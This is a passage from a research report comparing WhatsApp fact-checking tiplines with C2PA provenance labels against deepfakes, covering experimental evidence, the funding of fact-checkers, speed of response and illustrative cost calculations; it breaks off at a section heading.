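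## Do checks and labels change what people believe?

Checks and labels both change what people believe, but usually only slightly. In experiments, "AI-generated" labels and fact-checks sent over WhatsApp have mostly reduced belief in false items. Neither has reliably increased belief in genuine ones, and labels can reduce belief in true stories. The WhatsApp experiments tested written claims and news stories, so their results may not hold for deepfakes.

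### Three separate outcomes

Suppose a man receives the forged Tinubu voice note and then a correction. He may stop believing the note, as the checkers intend. He may also become suspicious of the next genuine recording of the president, or forward the fake anyway because he finds it funny. An experiment that measures only belief in the fake will miss the other two outcomes.

Most researchers report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If belief in a fake follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 standard deviations moves the average person to about the 40th percentile of the original distribution. That is a real change, but many people would still believe the fake.

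### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Lim (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, showed 527 Singapore residents 16 headlines in screenshots that imitated a WhatsApp chat with a fact-checking service. Half of the headlines were true. The chatbot called each one true or false, and half of its verdicts were deliberately wrong. Everyone took part in a single sitting, so the study did not measure lasting effects. Lim discarded 41 of the 568 responses because they were duplicates or gave the same answer throughout.

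People judged 71% of the headlines correctly when the verdict was right and 47% when it was wrong. Nobody judged headlines without a verdict, so it is uncertain how much a correct verdict helped. If right and wrong verdicts influenced people equally, they would have judged about 59% correctly on their own, and a verdict would have raised or lowered that by about 12 percentage points.

When a headline was checked wrongly, more than half of the answers about it followed the wrong verdict. A tipline could therefore mislead many of the people who ask about a real interview if its claim matching mistakes the interview for a debunked deepfake.

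The source of the verdict also mattered. Participants said they trusted the Singapore government most (5.45 out of 7) and AI systems least (4.51), but they followed 68% of the verdicts attributed to AI and only 58% of those attributed to the government. Lim suggests that people may have doubted the government's verdicts because many of the headlines concerned its own conduct. Brazil's electoral court may face the same doubts when it answers rumours about its voting machines. Wrong verdicts misled people most when they were attributed to AI, which is a reason for caution about Cofacts' automatic analyses.

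Participants recognised true headlines better when the chatbot named any checker than when it named none, but they were worse at recognising false headlines when it named the government or AI as the checker. Naming a checker may simply have made people more inclined to answer "true".

### Six months of fact-checks in South Africa

The longest trial tested regular fact-checks from Africa Check, a South African non-profit. Starting in October 2020, researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit adults who had WhatsApp. They randomly assigned people either to a control group or to receive three fact-checks every two weeks for six months. Some got a one-sentence verdict on each claim, with a link. Others got a version of Africa Check's podcast, *What's Crap on WhatsApp?*, lasting up to eight minutes. One version added sympathetic remarks about how fear for loved ones can lead people to believe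 rumours. Of the people who received fact-checks, 83% could also earn money from monthly quizzes about them.

Of the 8,947 people who qualified, 4,543 completed the final survey. Some of the others left before the fact-checks began. The groups lost similar shares, so comparing them is fair, but the results describe people willing to stay for six months. They were also young (28 on average) and mostly urban.

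At the end, participants judged two true and two false news stories that Africa Check had not covered. Those who had received the fact-checks and the paid quizzes were better than the control group at telling true from false by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. They were also more sceptical of four well-known conspiracy theories, by 0.11 standard deviations. They doubted false stories more without losing confidence in true ones, which is encouraging given the worry that fact-checking breeds cynicism.

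The effect on sharing depended on the format. People who received text messages or the sympathetic podcast reported sharing less of what they saw on social media, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Participants did not report checking suspicious items more often themselves. People whose paid quizzes were about popular culture improved little, which suggests that fact-checks do little good when sent to people with no particular interest in them.

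The trial measured whether regular fact-checks train people to judge new stories. A tipline user wants to know about one particular item, and an answer about that item should have a larger effect. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) came closer to testing this in Zimbabwe, where WhatsApp subscribers received messages about COVID-19 from a trusted source. In a survey of 864 people, the messages raised knowledge about the disease by 0.26 standard deviations.

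The messages also seemed to reduce the share of people breaking lockdown rules by 30 percentage points. The researchers measured this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which ones. This makes it easier to admit to breaking the rules, but the estimates tend to be imprecise. The study's subtitle calls the evidence preliminary, and an effect this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

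### Who passes a correction on

A tipline's answer reaches the rest of a family only if someone forwards it. Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* that people more often reshared corrections from someone close to them or someone who generally shared their politics.

The team's earlier report, *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), describes survey experiments in India, Pakistan and Nigeria. About 950 people in each country, roughly half of those who started, passed the attention checks, and most were urban men. Because these were surveys, the results are only a guide to what people do in their own chats.

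The findings suggest that a niece would be a more persuasive messenger than an unfamiliar fact-checking organisation. However, people with the same politics also tend to receive and believe the same rumours, so the most persuasive messenger may be the least likely to see a need for a correction. Interviewees in the same project described correcting others as very stressful. In another set of interviews, with 102 people in the UK, a strong norm of avoiding conflict discouraged people from challenging friends and relatives on messaging apps. A bot such as Auntie Meiyu could spare the niece that awkwardness by posting the correction itself.

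*Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation* (Kalogeropoulos and Rossini, 2025) analysed two nationally representative surveys in Brazil. People who belonged to WhatsApp groups with no personal ties reported seeing more misinformation and were more likely to believe it. The surveys can't show whether the groups caused this or attracted people who were already more credulous.

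The evidence is mixed on which format corrects beliefs best. Pasquetto and colleagues found that audio corrections interested people more and corrected beliefs better than text or images. In South Africa, short texts did at least as well as most of the podcasts tested. Length may explain the difference, since a voice message from a friend is less of a commitment than a podcast of several minutes.

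### What a label does to a fake

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The researchers randomly assigned whether the post carried a label and how the label was worded. Participants reported how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

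Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, but the effect depended on the wording. In the October experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The strongest label in December, which described the image as made by AI and potentially misleading, reduced belief by 0.34.

Labels had a weaker effect on sharing. On average they reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and the plain "AI-generated" label made little difference. This is unsurprising, since people also share things because they are funny or annoying. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) concludes from the research on labels that warnings about harm are better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Such a warning requires someone to judge the content, which a C2PA manifest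 can't do.

Some people may also keep the impression that a fake gave them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written arguments about policies such as geoengineering, and people found them just as persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label on an article made a representative sample of British adults rate it as less accurate but did not change their support for the policy it discussed. This may not apply to deepfakes, because an argument can still be good if AI wrote it, while a recording of a politician taking a bribe is worthless as evidence if AI made it.

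In a study of more than 400 people, labelling science posts as AI-generated had the reverse of the usual effect, making false posts more credible and true ones less credible, according to The Debrief. Some people may associate AI with expertise, at least on scientific subjects, so the same label may not work for every topic.

### What happens to everything without a label

When a platform labels some false posts, people may assume that it has checked the rest. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

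In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and asked whether the events shown had happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. Labels reduced belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased belief in unlabelled images by about 0.05.

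A platform that labels too few fakes could therefore raise average belief in fakes, because small increases for many unlabelled fakes can outweigh a large decrease for a few labelled ones. If the German figures apply to all fakes and a platform labels a share *p* of them, average belief falls only when 0.27*p* is greater than 0.054(1 − *p*), which means labelling more than about 17% of fakes. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI posts in Indicator's second audit. The comparison is rough, because the unlabelled images in the experiment included real photographs, and the spillover may shrink when people see few labels.

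*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe true claims and less willing to share them.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, separated the truth of a claim from the origin of its picture. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, covering all four combinations of true or false claims with real or AI-made images:

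| Claim | Image | Effect of introducing AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-made | People rejected the claim slightly more often |
| True | AI-made | People believed the claim less often |
| False | Real photograph | People believed the claim more often |
| True | Real photograph | No clear change |

The labels helped slightly. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But the labels also made false claims with real photographs, known as cheapfakes, more credible. This side effect could matter a lot, given how common cheapfakes were on the Checkpoint tipline.

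The team also calculated sensitivity, a measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones. It compares the share of true claims that people accept with the share of false claims they accept, and is zero when the two are equal. Labels left people slightly worse at judging the posts overall, lowering sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.41. At the participants' average level of caution, this means they accepted about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them.

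The loss of belief in true claims is probably rare in practice at present. The researchers could not find enough suitable true posts with AI images, so they had to create them by rewriting captions. Few news organisations illustrate their articles with realistic AI pictures.

### Believing a genuine photograph

In these experiments, people were already reluctant to believe true items, and AI labels did little to help. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some versions credited the photographer's agency or labelled the AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and the credits and labels did little to correct such mistakes.

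People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. They also thought less of the outlet. Some may have doubted the picture because they already distrusted the outlet, so mistaking a real photograph for an AI-made one may not have caused the whole difference.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which general warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, because viewers couldn't tell them apart. This supports part of Chesney and Citron's argument about the liar's dividend.

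Nearly all the label experiments tested notices that AI was involved, so they provide little evidence on whether a camera's signed record would make people more willing to believe a genuine photograph. A "captured with a camera" notice, like the one YouTube shows for some videos with C2PA data, could have a quite different effect.

### What people think a label means

An "AI-generated" label describes how an item was made, but many people also treat it as a judgement on whether the item is true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports on 4,976 British and American participants, who rated labelled headlines as less accurate even when the headlines were true or written by people. They did not take the label to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. People could make the same assumption about a labelled recording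 of a real speech, even if AI had only been used to remove traffic noise.

People may respond better to AI-made images when they are told why AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-made news images when the outlet explained that it was protecting someone's privacy than when it gave cost as the reason or only labelled the image. But the images still reduced trust in the outlet compared with photographs. Human rights groups that use AI to hide a witness's face therefore have good reason to explain why, though they may still lose some trust.

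People may misread Content Credentials in a more specific way, by confusing the credibility of the indicator with that of the media. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Feng and colleagues in which participants did this with indicators similar to C2PA's. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a false caption because the photograph's signature is valid, or distrust a genuine photograph because its record is broken. Andy Parsons of Adobe co-wrote the 2023 paper, so this evidence does not come only from C2PA's critics. Golaszewski and colleagues blame part of the risk on misleading promotional material and on advocates who have overstated what the technology can establish.

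Viewers could avoid some misreadings by opening the details behind a label, but none of these experiments shows how many would do so. As a rough comparison, participants in the South African trial clicked only about 11% of the links in their fact-check texts, although they had volunteered for a study about misinformation. The texts still worked because the verdict was in the message itself, whereas a small icon reveals an editing history only when someone taps it.

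People also doubt the labels themselves. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the participants whose labels were all correct said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. There were none, so they had probably mistaken real photographs for AI images, although the question's wording may have encouraged them to say yes. Even so, about three quarters of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

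### Why the two sets of results are hard to compare

It would be wrong to conclude from a 0.06 effect in South Africa and a 0.25 effect in the United States that labels work four times as well as fact-checks. The South African figure describes how well people judged new stories at the end of six months, whereas the American one describes belief in a single labelled post a few minutes later. The experiments also differ in other ways:

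| | Checks on messaging apps | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Singapore, South Africa, Zimbabwe, India, Pakistan, Nigeria | Mostly the United States, Britain and the European Union |
| Items | Written claims and news stories | Images, headlines and articles |
| What people learned | Whether a claim was true | Whether AI had made the item |
| Time before the test | Minutes to six months | Usually minutes |

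In earlier experiments, the effect of a single correction mostly faded within a few weeks, and the same could happen with labels. Most label experiments also told people to judge whether posts were true, which users scrolling through a feed rarely stop to do. Young and colleagues' topics for future research include differences between countries and how people respond to a mix of files with and without provenance.

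Tipline users differ from the participants in the studies on both sides. They write in because they already doubt something, so they may pay more attention to the answer, but they may also have less false belief to correct. The South African result for people without a financial incentive to read the fact-checks suggests that motivation matters a great deal. An experiment that gives everyone a verdict can't show what happens when only people with doubts ask for one.

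None of these studies compared a tipline's reply with a Content Credential on the same items. Johansson and colleagues' review groups tiplines with provenance cues because both give people context, but this classification doesn't test how their effects compare.

The closest comparison is in the October experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, where some people saw mock social media posts with a "False" label that mentioned independent fact-checkers, and others saw the same posts with an "AI-generated" label. The fact-check label reduced belief by 0.23 standard deviations and the AI label by 0.14, but the difference could be due to chance. All the participants were American. The experiment included no genuine images, so it can't show which label would do more harm if applied to a real recording.

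## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

A checking network spends most of its money on people, and every new recording takes more of their time. Provenance is expensive to set up, but signing one more file costs almost nothing. Grants, donations, volunteers and payments from technology companies support the networks, and many fact-checkers lost income in 2025. Large companies pay for most of the work on provenance, so its funding is more secure, but they decide how much of that work reaches the public.

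| Cost | Checking network | Signed provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Staff, software, detector subscriptions, training | Conformance, certificates, changes to cameras, newsrooms and platforms |
| Each new item | A checker's time, and sometimes an expert's | A fraction of a second of computing |
| Each repeat | Almost nothing, if the software recognises it | Almost nothing |
| Borne by users | Time, some privacy, perhaps mobile data | A phone that signs, for people who record events |

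### Small budgets and unpaid hours

The best figures on fact-checkers' finances are in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of signatories to the network's code of principles. Of the 141 that answered, about three quarters had a budget under $500,000 in 2025, and one in seven had $20,000 or less. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. The survey gives budgets only for the whole group, so it doesn't show what a tipline costs in Brazil or India.

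India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit does not appear to have published a budget. Meta announced its support for the unit in *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) without naming a sum.

Cofacts sells nothing and carries no advertising. It relies on donations, occasional grants and unpaid work, according to Chen, and spends some of the money on volunteers' travel to events. The human rights group Rights CoLab says the Open Culture Foundation, which supports open-source projects in Taiwan, helps Cofacts with crowdfunding.

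Cofacts reports about 250 new messages a week. If volunteers spent half an hour answering each one, they would contribute roughly 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs. At $10 an hour, that work would be worth $65,000 a year. Rights CoLab puts the figure at more than 650 messages a week, which would raise the value to about $169,000. The half hour and the wage are assumptions, and volunteers probably don't answer every message.

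Newsrooms don't have to write their own tipline software, because Meedan publishes its program, Check, as open source. But someone still has to pay Meedan's developers. The conservative American outlet TheBlaze reported that Meedan had received $5.7 million from the US government for its tipline work and $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

WhatsApp's charges are small by comparison, but a tipline that answers slowly pays more. Under the prices WhatsApp introduced in July 2025, a business can reply for free for 24 hours after a user's last message. After that, it has to send a pre-approved template, usually for a fee. Answers in the 2021 Indian data took nearly three days on average, so a tipline working at that pace would pay for many of its replies. LINE waives its equivalent fee for Cofacts.

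Detector licences are harder to price because companies often negotiate them privately. In the network's survey, 49% of organisations named high costs as an obstacle to using AI tools, though AI tools include much more than detectors.

### Repeats are cheap, but new deepfakes are not

Suppose checking a rumour takes $50 of somebody's working time. During India's 2019 election, people sent the "challenge vote" rumour to the Checkpoint tipline 2,121 times. If claim matching had recognised every copy, the check would have cost about two cents per submission, compared with $50 for a rumour that only one person asked about.

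A suspected deepfake costs more to check when nobody can find the original footage, because several forensic specialists may have to examine it. Three specialists each working two hours at $80 an hour would cost $480. Some may volunteer, but they can then examine only as many files as their spare time allows.

Once experts have reached a verdict on a deepfake, claim matching lets checkers answer later copies with almost no extra work. However, a forger can give a cloned voice a new script within minutes, and checkers then have to start again. In the survey, half of the organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work.

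### What it costs to sign

A small newspaper can sign its photographs without joining C2PA. It can buy software that has passed the conformance programme, as C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) recommends, and add its own name with a separate identity certificate. According to IPTC, the certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

Most of the expense comes from fitting the signing tool into the newsroom's systems. IPTC knows of only one conforming product, the Trufo Provenance Platform, that has built-in support for IPTC's recommended way of adding a publisher's identity. A newspaper that chooses another product may need a developer to add that support.

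Companies that write their own signing software have to put it through the conformance programme. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that applicants vouched for their own products in the first phase, so they didn't have to pay an outside auditor. Developers can also use free open-source tools from the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote the technology.

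Conformance still takes staff time. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, Grove warns that small teams may be unable to afford the first step. He runs SSL.com, which sells certificates and now gives makers of conforming products one free for a year. The company hopes some of them will later buy its premium service, but the offer removes one cost.

The free certificate comes with a limited number of time-stamps. Grove puts the limit at up to 10,000, while SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, puts it at 2,500 a year. Each signature takes a computer only a fraction of a second, but a newspaper with its own signing tool that published 20 photographs a day, each in three sizes, would need 21,900 time-stamps a year, more than either allowance.

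For people who film events, the main cost is the phone. Google's Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs, and the basic model cost $799 in the United States when it went on sale in August 2025. That is several times the price of a basic Android phone.

### An illustrative comparison

A tipline's cost per answer can be set against the cost of each label that a viewer notices. No platform appears to have published what it spends on reading provenance records and showing labels, so the comparison needs several assumptions:

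- The tipline has fixed costs of $100,000 a year.
- Each new item costs $50 to check, and answering a repeat costs one cent.
- A quarter of the tips are new. This is close to the share of Checkpoint's text messages that were still separate after matching.
- One platform and the AI companies whose marks it reads spend $10 million a year on marking and labelling.
- Of the people who see a deceptive AI-made post, between 3% and 14% notice a label. These are the rough estimates for Instagram and LinkedIn, which are partly guesses themselves.

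| | Low volume | High volume |
|---|---|---|
| Tips a year | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per answered tip, 25% new | $32.50 | $13.50 |
| Cost per answered tip, 5% new | $22.50 | $3.50 |
| Views of deceptive AI posts a year | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Cost per noticed label, 14% notice | $7 | 7 cents |
| Cost per noticed label, 3% notice | $33 | 33 cents |

Fixed costs come to $20 per tip at low volume and $1 at high volume. Checking averages $12.50 per tip at either volume because a quarter of the tips are new. The share of new tips therefore matters most for a busy tipline. If it fell from 25% to 5%, the tipline would save an average of $10 per tip. But new users tend to bring new claims, as they did in Brazil, so a growing tipline can't count on that saving.

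Deepfakes raise the cost. If one new item in ten needed $500 of expert work, the busy tipline's cost per answer would rise from $13.50 to about $24.75.

Answering every tip sent to the busy tipline would cost about $1.35 million a year, even though the tipline looks efficient. Only 17% of the organisations in the survey had a budget of $1 million or more, so a real tipline would probably leave many tips unanswered.

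At high volume, labels cost far less per person than tipline answers. Even if the $10 million guess were ten times too low, each label that someone notices would cost between 70 cents and $3.30. But an answer can tell someone whether a claim is true, which a label can't, and it can reach more than one person. If somebody posts an answer in a family group where 20 people read it, the busy tipline's cost falls from $13.50 to about 68 cents per reader.

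### How fact-checkers lost income in 2025 and 2026

Since 2016, Meta has paid independent fact-checkers to check posts on its platforms. Nearly 160 projects took part in Meta's programme in early 2025, about a third of the active fact-checking projects in the world, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States, and replaced it there with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections.

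The programme continued elsewhere, but fact-checkers' income from it still fell. Participants in the survey by the International Fact-Checking Network estimated where their money came from:

| Source | Average share of revenue, 2024 | Average share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |

The 2025 averages for all eleven income sources add up to about 128%, probably because each average leaves out organisations that gave no figure for that source. Meta's share across the whole group may therefore be lower than 34%. Among the 85 organisations that answered a separate question about Meta's programme, 38% got more than half of their income from it.

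Revenue fell at 45% of the fact-checking organisations in 2025, and 38% cut full-time staff. Only 23% described their finances as sustainable. A year earlier, only 29% had expected layoffs, and 8% had thought they might close (何, 2025, *【2024年事實查核形勢報告】科技公司紛畫界線 加深查核組織營運不確定性*, Taiwan FactCheck Center).

The Duke Reporters' Lab counts closures, which a survey of surviving organisations would miss. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, found that more than 30 projects stopped in 2025 while 10 started. Those that stopped include Logically Facts, which had helped examine the bitcoin recordings in Maharashtra and closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. Still, 437 projects were active in June 2026, only about 4% fewer than a year before. Most fact-checkers have survived, but with less money and fewer staff, so they have less time for difficult recordings.

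Cuts in American aid made things worse. Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media in more than 100 countries, lost 95% of the $126 million it was due to receive from the US government in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Science journalism on the ropes worldwide as U.S. aid cuts bite*. That money supported many kinds of journalism, so it is unclear how much would have reached fact-checkers.

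Research funding shrank too. Indicator confirmed that the US National Science Foundation had terminated at least 25 misinformation research grants, worth $24.5 million in total, though the researchers had already spent most of the money. It is unclear whether the cuts affected Meedan.

Some new funding is available, but the grants are small. In July 2026, fundsforNGOs' *Technical Support and Small Grant for Fact-Checking Platforms in Nigeria* (2026) advertised EU-backed grants of up to €4,094.65 each, along with technical help. At $50 a check, the largest grant would pay for checking roughly 100 new claims.

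The Taiwan FactCheck Center shows how vulnerable a professional organisation can be to losing a major donor. It accepts only private donations, to avoid conflicts of interest with the government. Meta supplied about half of its 2025 budget and Google more than 30%, according to Taiwan News, which said Meta's future support was in doubt. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the centre faced an "existential crisis".

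Cofacts doesn't depend on Meta's money in this way, but its volunteers often answer with a link to a professional fact-check, so they would have to do more of the research themselves if the centre closed.

### Can unpaid notes replace paid checkers?

In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. The company said it hoped the notes would make its fact-checking programme unnecessary, but it set no date and promised that independent fact-checking would continue during the test (*Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, Buenos Aires Times). *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (Reta, 2026) reports that 14 agencies in the region take part in the programme. One is AFP, the news agency for which Reta wrote the article, which therefore has a financial interest in the outcome.

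Meta says that its American users now add notes to twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers used to label. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that only 3% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Both can be true, because volunteers may choose different posts from professionals. A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis that Meta's programme is newer than X's and needs time.

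Community notes do worse in languages with few contributors. The Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025), a submission to Meta's Oversight Board that argues for keeping professional fact-checkers, found in X's public data that users had written 2,241 notes in Indian languages by December 2025. Only 55 had the "helpful" rating that a note needs before other users see it. For that rating, X requires agreement between raters who usually disagree, and a small language community may not have enough such raters.

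Community Notes can't replace a tipline. Users attach them to public posts, so a forged voice note in an encrypted family chat would never get one.

### Provenance depends on a few companies

C2PA has more than 400 members outside its steering committee, which includes Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Because the standard is open and much of the software is free, a company that left could not stop others from using them, but it could stop adding credentials to its own products or showing them to its users.

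Publishers also depend on C2PA's trust list. On 1 January 2026, the current list replaced an interim one, and validators no longer have to accept content signed under the old list. Some viewers' software may therefore no longer recognise older files from publishers that adopted the standard early.

Meta has influence over both defences. It owns WhatsApp, which carries the tiplines. It also pays many of the fact-checkers who answer them, supported the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, and has a seat on C2PA's steering committee. A change in Meta's policy could cost a fact-checker its main income and determine whether Instagram users see credentials.

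Laws may make some of this support harder to withdraw. A platform that has to comply with California's law can't stop showing provenance data just to save money. None of the labelling laws requires platforms to pay fact-checkers, but regulation may still influence what Meta does. Meta left Brazil out of its Latin American test, and Ivan Paganotti, a journalism researcher at the University of São Paulo, told Reta that Brazil's stricter rules could lead the company to a different decision there.

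## Which gives an answer sooner, and can the two work together?

Provenance gives an answer in seconds when a file still carries a signal and software reads it. A checking network usually needs days for a new recording, but it can also deal with the many files that carry no signal. Fact-checkers already combine the two by looking for watermarks in suspicious files. A more ambitious idea, in which phones would recognise known fakes inside encrypted chats, is still only a proposal and has serious drawbacks.

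### Where a network loses time

A network's delay has three parts: the time before somebody submits an item, the time checkers take to judge it, and the time the verdict takes to reach the people who saw the item.

Nobody seems to have measured how long people wait before they write to a tipline. Kazemi and colleagues came closest by comparing when images appeared in public groups with when they reached the Checkpoint tipline. Popular images usually arrived early, but around 10% of images had been in the groups for more than a month before anyone submitted them. Some items are never submitted. Meedan's *Silent disinformation* counted 2,369 requests to six Brazilian fact-checking agencies during an election period, from 6 August to 27 October 2024. That is about five a day for each agency, fewer than they had expected.

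Indian fact-checkers took nearly three days on average to answer a text claim in 2021. Users notice such waits, and many people who wrote to Checkpoint wrote again to ask what had happened to their item.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tracked images in public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections. Among images that appeared in at least two groups, about 80% stopped circulating within two days, so a verdict on the third day would come too late for most of them. The rest could last for months. In Brazil and India, about 40% of shares came more than a day after an image first appeared, and 20% came more than a week after. A third-day verdict in those countries would therefore come before between 20% and 40% of shares.

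The team also simulated how a contagious item would spread, using the real gaps between posts. In the Indian groups, 60% of users had seen it within 200 minutes. In Brazil it took about two days to reach half of users, and in Indonesia more than two weeks to reach 80%. The Indian figure may be too high for ordinary chats, because some accounts behaved like automated spammers. Limits on forwarding slowed the simulated spread by up to a factor of ten but didn't stop highly viral items. Slower spread still gives a tipline's checkers more time.

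False items can outlast true ones. In *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020), false texts circulated for 7 hours on average and accurate ones for less than 3, while false images lasted 5.6 hours and accurate ones about half an hour. The times varied so widely that a few long-lived rumours probably account for much of the difference. In *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups*, Caetano, Almeida and Magno (2019) found that chains of messages containing false information lasted longer and reached more people in political groups than in other groups.

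### Why provenance is either instant or no help

If a platform reads a provenance signal during an upload, the first viewer can see a label, so none of the three delays applies. If the file carries no signal, waiting won't produce one, but a verification network may find the original footage within days.

A watermark can also survive without anyone checking for it. The one in the fake Mitch McConnell photograph lasted through screenshots and reposts, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. eWeek reported in *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) that fact-checkers at Snopes found it. The software could have identified the picture within seconds of its first appearance, but someone had to run the check.

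### False images that kept circulating

The third delay is the time a verdict takes to reach the people who saw the item, and it may never reach them. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) searched public political groups on WhatsApp for images that fact-checkers had found false, and counted the shares before and after the first published check.

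| | Brazil, 2018 | India, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| False images found | 135 | 205 |
| Total shares | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Shares after the check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

One Indian image accounts for more than 1,000 of the later shares. Without it, the Indian figure falls to 71.7%.

Even that seems high. In the same election, Kazemi and colleagues found that only 38.9% of image shares came after somebody had submitted the image to the tipline, which should happen before a verdict. One possible reason is that the fact-checked set included old pictures that people recycled for the election. If a fact-checker had debunked a picture before the monitoring began, every share in the data would count as coming after the check. The matching software also tolerates a little added text, so it may have counted some copies that people had marked as fake.

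The figures show that plenty of copies stay in circulation after fact-checkers publish a check on a website. The fact-checks may still have reduced sharing, but nobody knows how often people would have shared the images without them.

### Three constructed cases

The two systems are easier to compare on the same items. Suppose that each of these reaches 100,000 people:

1. A forger uses an open-weight model to clone an Indian minister's voice, and people forward the voice note in Telugu on WhatsApp.
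2. A trader in Ghana films police taking bribes on a cheap phone. Officials say that AI made the video.
3. Someone makes a fake clip of a flood with a large company's AI video generator and posts it publicly. Half of its viewers see the public post, and the other half receive the clip in private chats.

The calculation combines published figures with guesses:

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed? |
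|---|---|---|
| First exposure to first submission | 6 hours | Assumed |
| Submission to verdict, Telugu voice note | 3.2 days | Measured on text in 2021, assumed for audio |
| Extra time for audio specialists | 1 day | Assumed |
| Time to authenticate the trader's video | 4 days | Assumed |
| Submission to verdict, flood clip | 2.9 days | Measured on text in 2021, assumed for video |
| People who write to a tipline | 1 in 2,500 | Estimated from 2019 counts in India, assumed for one item |
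| People who read each tipline answer | 20 | Assumed |
| People who often get news from the radio | 59% | Measured in 38 African countries |
| Regular listeners who hear the check | 10% | Assumed |
| Clips that the platform labels | 14% to 67% | Measured on Instagram and LinkedIn |
| Public viewers who notice a label | 50% | Assumed |

For the voice note, 40 people would write to the tipline (100,000 ÷ 2,500). If each answer had 20 readers, it would reach 800 people. The results are:

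| Case | System | Time to an answer | Verdict | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu voice note | Tipline | 4.5 days | AI-made, or inconclusive if noisy | 800 |
| | Provenance | Never | None | 0 |
| Trader's video | Reporters and radio | 4.3 days | Genuine, if other evidence exists | 5,900 |
| | Provenance | Never | None | 0 |
| Flood clip | Tipline | 3.2 days | Fake | 800 |
| | Provenance | Seconds | AI-made | 3,500 to 16,750 on average |

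The reach figures depend heavily on guesses, so only the large differences mean much. If ten times as many people wrote to the tipline, it would still reach only 8% of those who heard the voice note.

#### The voice note

A listener could forward the note to India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit. But if the note spread as quickly as in the Indian simulation, most people would hear it on the first day and get the answer long afterwards, if at all.

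Specialists may need more than the extra day. Wojciak and anlen describe a disputed recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, for which one team made its own AI version of his voice to compare with the file. Such work takes advanced expertise. The verdict also depends on the sound quality, since requiring three detectors to agree helps little when the file is noisy.

Provenance can't help here. The forger's model added no watermark, and WhatsApp wouldn't have displayed one anyway.

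#### The trader's video

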